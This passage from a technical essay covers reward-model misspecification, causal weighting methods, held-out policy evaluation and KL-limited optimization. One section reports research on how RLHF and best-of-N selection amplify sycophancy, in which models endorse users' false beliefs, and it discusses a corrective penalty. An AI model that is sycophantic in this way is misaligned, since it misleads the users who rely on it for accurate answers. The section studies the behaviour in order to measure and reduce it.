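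The paper also claims that RLHF needs less data than DPO when only $k$ out of $d$ features affect the reward. In a two-token task, its upper bound on RLHF's squared error is of order $k \log d / n$ for $n$ comparisons, while its lower bound on DPO's is of order $d/n$. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, DPO's bound is about 14 times larger, ignoring constants. However, the RLHF bound requires an estimator that searches over subsets of features, which is generally impractical. The bound for the practical estimator is of order $\sqrt{k \log d/n}$. The lower bound for DPO applies only once $n$ is roughly $d^2$ or more, where the practical estimator's guarantee is weaker than DPO's, so the proof establishes an advantage only for the impractical estimator.

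### How far the comparison with regression weights goes

A misspecified reward model, like a misspecified effect model, converges to a projection that depends on how people collected the data. This projection can rank two actions in the wrong order.

There is also a resemblance in the weights. If the true difference in reward between two answers is $z$ and the fitted difference is $\hat z$, a pair's contribution to the loss is approximately

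$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,n_{ab}\,p_{ab}(1-p_{ab})\,(z - \hat z)^2$$

when the error is small. The factor $p(1-p)$ has the same form as an overlap weight. But here $p$ is the probability that an answer wins, not the probability that someone chose an action. The fit is closest for pairs that raters compared often and on which they were evenly split. Unlike overlap weights, these weights depend on the outcomes themselves.

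The approximation is inaccurate for large errors because the logistic curve flattens at both ends. The fitted reward is not, in general, a weighted average of true rewards with fixed weights, or any other linear function of them. Even a change of scale can alter the ranking. In the example with three answers, suppose raters compared the first and third answers 3.5 times as often as each other pair. With true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, DPO correctly ranks the second answer above the first. With true rewards of 5, 10 and 0, it ranks the first above the second. In a linear regression, multiplying every outcome by five would multiply every coefficient by five, so their order would stay the same.

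### Data that favor one class, a reward that favors the other

Developers often want to know whether a reward model favors a whole class of answers, such as those that agree with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study prompts in which the user states a false belief, which an answer can either endorse (sycophancy) or correct. If the choices between answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the average fitted reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers equals the average log-odds that an agreeing answer is chosen over a correcting one.

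Average log-odds can be negative even when the average win rate is above 50%. Suppose agreement wins 60% of comparisons against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% against the tenth. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are −0.09 because the rare, lopsided loss outweighs the narrow wins. Corrections therefore have the higher average reward.

When the choices don't follow the formula, the fitted reward can also contradict the log-odds. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a counterexample, and an invented example shows how it can happen. Suppose the starting model gives a clear correction 75% of the time, a garbled correction 20% and an agreeing answer 5%, and developers compare random pairs of its answers. Raters prefer each kind of correction to an agreeing answer 52% of the time. When they compare a clear correction with a garbled one, they notice the garbling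 and choose the clear one 99% of the time.

With the reward for agreement set to zero, the fitted rewards are +0.58 for clear corrections and −2.60 for garbled ones. Corrections average −0.09, so the reward favors agreement on average, even though raters preferred correction in every comparison between the two. The many comparisons between clear and garbled corrections lower the fitted reward for garbled ones so much that the model cannot also represent raters' narrow preference for them over agreement.

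The paper gives a condition that rules this out for Bradley–Terry models. It assumes that all the true and predicted probabilities in comparisons between the two classes lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. If $\epsilon$ is the model's average error in predicting those comparisons, the sign is right when the average log-odds exceed $\epsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$. In the example this threshold is about 2.9, which corresponds to a win rate of 95%. The condition is therefore useful only when the preference is strong or the fit is close.

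### How optimization amplifies a spurious preference

Shapira and colleagues also derive how training changes any behavior $g(x,y)$, such as agreement with a false belief. If the policy can take any form,

$$E_\pi[g] - E_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

Training amplifies a behavior exactly when the behavior is positively correlated with the exponential of the reward among the starting model's own answers. When the penalty is large, the condition is that answers with the behavior have a higher average reward than answers without it. In the example with garbled corrections, agreement increases very slightly at $\beta = 20$. At $\beta = 1$ it falls from 5% to 3.6%, because the policy moves towards clear corrections, which have the highest reward.

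The opposite can happen when a few bad answers get very high scores. Suppose half of the starting model's answers agree with the user and the other half are corrections, each with a reward of 1. Of the agreeing answers, 90% have a reward of 0 and 10% have a reward of 5, for an average of 0.5. At a cautious setting of $\beta = 10$, training reduces agreement slightly, to 49%. At a more aggressive $\beta = 1$, it raises agreement to 85%. A developer who tested only $\beta = 10$ would wrongly expect training at $\beta = 1$ to reduce agreement too.

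To see how common such preferences are, the researchers took a set of questions that each included a false hint from the user. For each question, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the hint and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write $N$ answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-$N$. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher on average and fell on the others.

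Part of this result follows from the setup, since picking answers by a reward that favors agreement tends to select agreement. But the average gap did predict the direction of the effect under stronger selection, and a gap measured on one model's answers also held for another's. The experiment did not trace the preference back to the raters. The paper suggests that raters may reward supportive answers or share the user's mistake, and conjectures that the bias is worse when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers.

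As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the trained policy that keeps agreement at its original rate. It subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{E_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agrees}]}{E_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{corrects}]}\right\}.$$

In the example with a few very high scores, a penalty of 1.76 at $\beta = 1$ brings agreement back to 50%. The penalty does not change which agreeing answers the policy makes more likely, so those with a reward of 5 still grow from 10% to 94% of all agreeing answers. The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and the researchers did not test the penalty in training.

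In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) argues that building one set of preferences into the model, as RLHF does, works well if the reward is accurate and the goal is stable. If the goal may change or the reward may be wrong, Gans recommends leaving the model more general and applying preferences afterwards, for example by scoring several candidate answers and choosing among them.

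Using the reward model only to choose among sampled answers, as in best-of-$N$, doesn't remove the bias. Best-of-$N$ multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile $u$ of the reward distribution by $Nu^{N-1}$. With 16 candidates, that factor is 16 for the highest-scoring answers and about 0.0005 for the median one, so a spurious preference can grow here too. But a developer who discovers the error can replace the reward model without retraining the language model.

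## How can a reward signal be checked or corrected before it is optimized?

An analyst can replace the weights inherited from the logging policy, measure how much a conclusion depends on them, and test the resulting policy on data not used to choose it. Each step catches errors that the others miss. Limiting how far the optimizer can change the policy reduces the harm from the remaining errors, but it cannot correct a reward that favors the wrong changes from the start.

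### Choosing the weights

The DR-learner weights every case equally, regardless of the logging policy. Its scores, or pseudo-outcomes, correct the predicted effect using each case's prediction error divided by the probability of the action it received, so that each case also represents similar cases that received the other action. *Towards optimal doubly robust estimation of heterogeneous causal effects* (2020) fits the predictions on one part of the data, then regresses the scores on the context in another part.

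When the estimated propensity $\hat e$ and the outcome predictions $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_0$ are wrong, the average score in a context differs from the true effect by

$$(\hat e - e)\left[\frac{\hat\mu_1 - \mu_1}{\hat e} + \frac{\hat\mu_0 - \mu_0}{1 - \hat e}\right].$$

This product is zero if either factor is zero, so one correct model is enough. If both models are wrong, the error depends on how rare the action was. Suppose $\hat\mu_1$ is 0.10 too high, $\hat\mu_0$ is correct, and the propensity estimate is off by two percentage points. If the true propensity is 50% and the estimate is 52%, the error in the effect is about 0.004. If the true propensity is 5% and the estimate is 3%, the error is about −0.067. Morzywołek and colleagues derive an error bound for the DR-learner that also has terms that grow as the propensity approaches 0 or 1.

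Rare actions also make the scores noisy, as *CATE meets ML* (2021) warns. If a case received an action with a propensity of 2%, an outcome one point above its prediction adds 50 points to its score. In the harmful rollout, where the action helped group A and hurt the larger group B, equal weighting raised the standard error only from 0.11 to 0.13 with 1,000 cases. If staff had used the action on 1% of group B instead of 5%, only about eight cases in that group would have had it, and the standard error would be 0.29 with equal weights and 0.13 with overlap weights.

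Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller show how to choose the weights when the action is an amount. Take any function $\alpha(D)$ that averages zero over the log. Under mild conditions,

$$E[\alpha(D)\,Y] = \int \omega(t)\,r'(t)\,dt, \qquad \omega(t) = E[\,1\{D \ge t\}\,\alpha(D)\,],$$

where $r'$ is again the slope of the response curve. The argument is the one that gave the hump-shaped weights of a regression, with $\alpha(D)$ in place of $(D - E[D])/\mathrm{Var}(D)$. An analyst who wants particular weights $\omega$ can therefore work backwards. If the amounts have density $f$ and the weights fall smoothly to zero at the ends, the function to use is $\alpha(d) = -\omega'(d)/f(d)$.

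| Quantity wanted | $\alpha(d)$ |
|---|---|
| Regression slope | $(d - E[D])/\mathrm{Var}(D)$ |
| Average slope over the logged cases | $-f'(d)/f(d)$ |
| Average gain per unit from raising every amount by $\delta$ | $(f(d-\delta) - f(d))/(\delta f(d))$ |

The last row is the most useful for a planned change. In the earlier example with standard normal amounts and the true response $2d - d^2$, the regression slope was 2. With 10,000 cases and outcome noise with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen weights give:

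| Increase in every amount | Gain implied by the regression slope | Gain estimated with chosen weights | Standard error from outcome noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 6 | −3 | 0.90 |

The new weights estimate each gain correctly on average, but the estimates quickly get noisier as the increase gets larger. An increase of 3 would put half of all cases above an amount of 3, where the log has only about 14 cases.

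The same method works with context variables, provided $\alpha$ averages zero within each context. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller also give a doubly robust version. It starts from a fitted response curve and adds $\alpha$ times each case's prediction error. They caution that in small samples these estimates may be too noisy and too sensitive to the settings of the prediction methods. Choosing weights does not change the form of the effect model, so a straight line fitted to the scores is still only the closest straight line.

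### Testing how much the weights matter

An analyst may not know which weights are right, or may have to convince people who prefer different ones. Vilfort (2026), in *Robust Inference for Weighted Estimands*, offers a test of whether a conclusion holds for a whole range of weights. Suppose the log has several independent groups with true effects $\tau_k$, and the estimate for each has standard error $\sigma_k$. If the analyst uses weights $w_k$ and a critic prefers $\lambda_k$, their averages differ by at most

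$$\sqrt{\sum_k \frac{(\tau_k - \bar\tau)^2}{\sigma_k^2}} \;\times\; \sqrt{\sum_k (\lambda_k - w_k)^2 \sigma_k^2},$$

where $\bar\tau$ is the average effect weighted by precision. The first factor measures how much the effects vary, and the second measures how far apart the weights are.

In the harmful rollout, the overlap weights are 57% and 43%, and the population shares are 20% and 80%. The two factors are about 6.97 and 0.079. Their product, 0.55, equals the gap between the regression's +0.352 and the true average of −0.2, because the limit is always exact with two groups.

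The estimates of the true effects are noisy, so Vilfort computes an upper confidence limit for the first factor. Vilfort then multiplies this limit by the largest distance to any permitted weights and widens the confidence interval accordingly. With 95% confidence at each step, the final interval has at least 90% coverage. If the estimates in the rollout example equal the true effects, the upper limit is about 8.6. A one-sided interval then includes zero once group A's weight falls from 57% to about 47%. Group A is 20% of the population, so the positive estimate does not support a rollout to everyone.

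Vilfort first applies the method to a study of internet access in Peruvian primary schools. The original regression estimated a gain of 0.110 standard deviations in second-grade math scores five years after connection. Vilfort allows any nonnegative weights that yield an estimate at least as precise as that of a standard alternative to the regression. The robust estimate is 0.099, with an interval from 0.055 to 0.143, and the interval would include zero only if the permitted standard error rose by 55%. For reading, the estimate is 0.042 and the interval just includes zero.

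The second application is Project STAR, a class-size experiment in which contamination between actions was negligible. With equal weight on each of 78 schools, small classes raised scores by 0.188 standard deviations, with an ordinary interval from 0.133 to 0.242. The robust interval includes zero if the weights shift by an amount no larger than the shift from dropping two schools. Vilfort concludes that the result is sensitive to small changes in the weights.

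That conclusion seems too pessimistic. The schools gaining weight would need effects about seven standard deviations below average for such a small shift to bring an average of 0.188 down to zero. The method allows this because it limits only the total variation in effects, all of which could come from one school with a noisy estimate. Failing the test is therefore only weak evidence that the weights matter, although passing it is strong evidence that they do not.

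An optimizer's choice depends on whether one action is better than another. The analyst can run the same test on the difference between two actions' effects in each group, since Vilfort's guarantee does not depend on what the group-level quantities are. The test can't detect errors in those quantities, such as confounding within a group.

### Testing the policy on held-out data

Even a poor effect model can recommend a good policy, so it makes sense to test the policy directly. The doubly robust estimate of policy value uses cases that the analyst set aside before fitting anything:

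$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left[\hat\mu_{\pi(X_i)}(X_i) + \frac{1\{D_i = \pi(X_i)\}}{P(D_i \mid X_i)}\big(Y_i - \hat\mu_{\pi(X_i)}(X_i)\big)\right].$$

The first term is the model's prediction for the action the policy would choose. The second term corrects this prediction using the cases that received that action.

Take the log in which the detailed prompt lowered accuracy on easy queries from 80% to 70% and raised it on hard ones from 30% to 50%. The one-effect model estimated a gain of 5 points everywhere and recommended the detailed prompt for every query. It predicts an accuracy of 82% on easy queries and 47% on hard ones with that prompt, or 64.5% overall. With 1,000 held-out queries that match the true rates, the correction is:

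| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out queries | 500 | 500 |
| Queries with the detailed prompt | 100 | 400 |
| Correct answers predicted for those queries | 82 | 188 |
| Correct answers observed | 70 | 200 |
| Observed minus predicted, divided by propensity | −60 | +15 |

The corrections total −45 correct answers per 1,000 queries, which lowers the estimate from 64.5% to the true value of 60%. Staff were already getting 62%, so the policy would have lowered that by 2 points, although the model predicted a 2.5-point improvement.

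With a thousand queries, the estimated change from current practice has a standard error of about 2.1 points. That is just precise enough to cast doubt on the promised gain, but the company would need about 4,500 queries for the loss to be twice its standard error.

Many researchers skip this correction. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) identifies 55 papers published in *Management Science* over the past decade that reported gains from a learned policy. In 53 of them, researchers used a fitted model to estimate the outcomes of actions that nobody took. Some defended this by citing accurate models, random assignment, flexible model families or separate samples for learning and evaluation. Bastani and colleagues construct examples in which the reported gain is arbitrarily wrong even when all four conditions hold.

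Checking a reward model against a second model fitted to a separate sample fails when both have the same wrong form, because they make the same error. In the prompt example, a one-effect model fitted to fresh data would again predict 64.5%. A flexible model family can also fail, because regularization pulls predictions towards zero where data are scarce, and the optimizer can exploit the resulting errors.

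Bastani and colleagues also simulated assigning refugees to cities, using data in which no policy could beat random assignment. A published evaluation method still estimated employment gains of around 60%, similar to the 22–75% reported in real studies. The simulation doesn't prove that the reported gains were false. After seeing the critique, one of the original research teams produced new estimates without a fitted model, and Bastani and colleagues accept that these establish gains.

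The held-out estimate requires correct propensities or accurate outcome predictions, and any unmeasured confounding still biases it. It also cannot test an action that the log does not contain. For a newly written prompt, no logged case matches, so the correction is zero and the formula returns the model's prediction.

### Why the highest score is too high

Even if every estimated effect is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over repeated logs, the highest estimate is still too high on average. An action can rank first because it is good or because its estimate came out too high by chance, so choosing the highest estimate favors overestimates. In symbols, $E[\max_k \hat\tau_k] \ge \max_k E[\hat\tau_k]$.

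The bias grows with the number of candidates. If all candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, the winner's score is too high by an average of 1.5 standard errors with 10 candidates, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which this bias can lead a learner to choose the worse of two paths. One path earns exactly 0, and the other leads to many actions whose rewards average −0.1, with a standard deviation of 1. If the learner tried ten of these actions once each, the best would appear to earn about 1.4, so the second path could look better.

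*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates three quantities that a decision maker might care about. Suppose two prompts have true accuracies of 70% and 68%, but a test estimates them at 69% and 73%. A company picks the second prompt because its estimate is higher. That estimate is 5 points above the prompt's true accuracy and 3 points above the best prompt's true accuracy. The regret, which is the accuracy lost by not picking the best prompt, is always the first gap minus the second, or 2 points here.

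A correction that helps with one of these quantities can hurt with another. Berman and colleagues recommend choosing the winner with the uncorrected estimates because they use all the data. In their simulations, cross-fitting predicted the winner's performance with the least bias, unless the treatments differed greatly. Corrections usually add variance, so a company may be less certain that the winner beats its current default.

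More data reduces the bias from noise, but errors from a misspecified model remain. If those errors have a standard deviation of 0.09 across 1,000 equally good candidates, the winner's score is too high by about 0.29 even with unlimited data. Testing the winner on held-out data removes both biases if the propensities are correct. But testing 100 policies on the same held-out data and reporting the best result reintroduces selection bias.

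### Keeping the optimizer near the data

An optimizer can also keep the new policy close to the logging policy, with a hard limit (a trust region) or a penalty such as the KL term in RLHF. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the new policy multiplies the logged probability of each action by $e^{s/\beta}$, where $s$ is the action's score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. For a yes-or-no action with a single estimated effect, this multiplies the odds of acting by the same factor in every case. The overlap-weighted effect is the right one to use for such a change, as *Marginal Interventional Effects* (2022) also shows.

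The result extends to actions described by a vector $A$. Suppose the score is $\theta^{*\prime}A$, where $\theta^*$ comes from the residual regression with exact predictions. When the penalty is strong, the average outcome changes by approximately

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\theta^{*\prime}A,\; Y \mid X)\big] = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\theta^{*\prime}\,E[V(X)]\,\theta^*,$$

where $V(X)$ is again the covariance matrix of the action given the context. The equality is the condition that defines least squares, and the right-hand side is never negative. A sufficiently small step of this kind therefore improves on the logging policy whenever the right-hand side is positive, even if the effect model is wrong and its coefficients are contaminated.

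Whether limited optimization helps or harms depends on the type of limit. In the earlier example with formality and detail, the regression gave formality a coefficient of +0.6, although its true effect was −0.2. Making every prompt even slightly more formal while holding detail fixed therefore worsens outcomes. Optimizing with a KL penalty instead makes the formal prompts already in the log more common. Those prompts tended to have the right level of detail for the query, so the average outcome rises by $0.36/\beta$.

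The guarantee covers only small steps, and the reward doesn't show how small they must be. In the example with normal amounts, the linear reward $2d$ leads to these policies:

| Penalty $\beta$ | Average amount | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | −8 |

A held-out test can help choose $\beta$, and is most precise for cautious policies, which resemble the log. The company could also take a small step, collect new data and refit. With $\beta = 4$, the average amount moves to 0.5, where the refitted slope is 1 instead of 2. The next steps move the average to 0.75 and then 0.875, approaching the best average amount, 1.

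Bastani and colleagues mention another approach, which is to maximize a conservative lower bound on the improvement instead of the estimate. The bound protects against noise, but not necessarily against a model with the wrong form. In the same example, the linear model predicts a gain of 6 at an amount of 3, with a standard error of about 0.09. Subtracting two standard errors still gives a gain of 5.8, but the true change is −3.

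Limiting optimization cannot correct a reward that has the wrong sign among actions the log covers well. When a straight line predicted the use of the detailed prompt, the estimated effect was −0.34, although the prompt helped on hard queries and did no harm elsewhere. Both prompts appeared at every difficulty level, so a coverage check would have found no problem. A penalized optimizer would use the detailed prompt slightly less often, and a stronger penalty would only reduce the loss. A held-out test with the correct propensities could detect this error, given enough data. If the wrong sign came from unmeasured confounding, the held-out test could have the same error, and the company would need a randomized trial to detect it.
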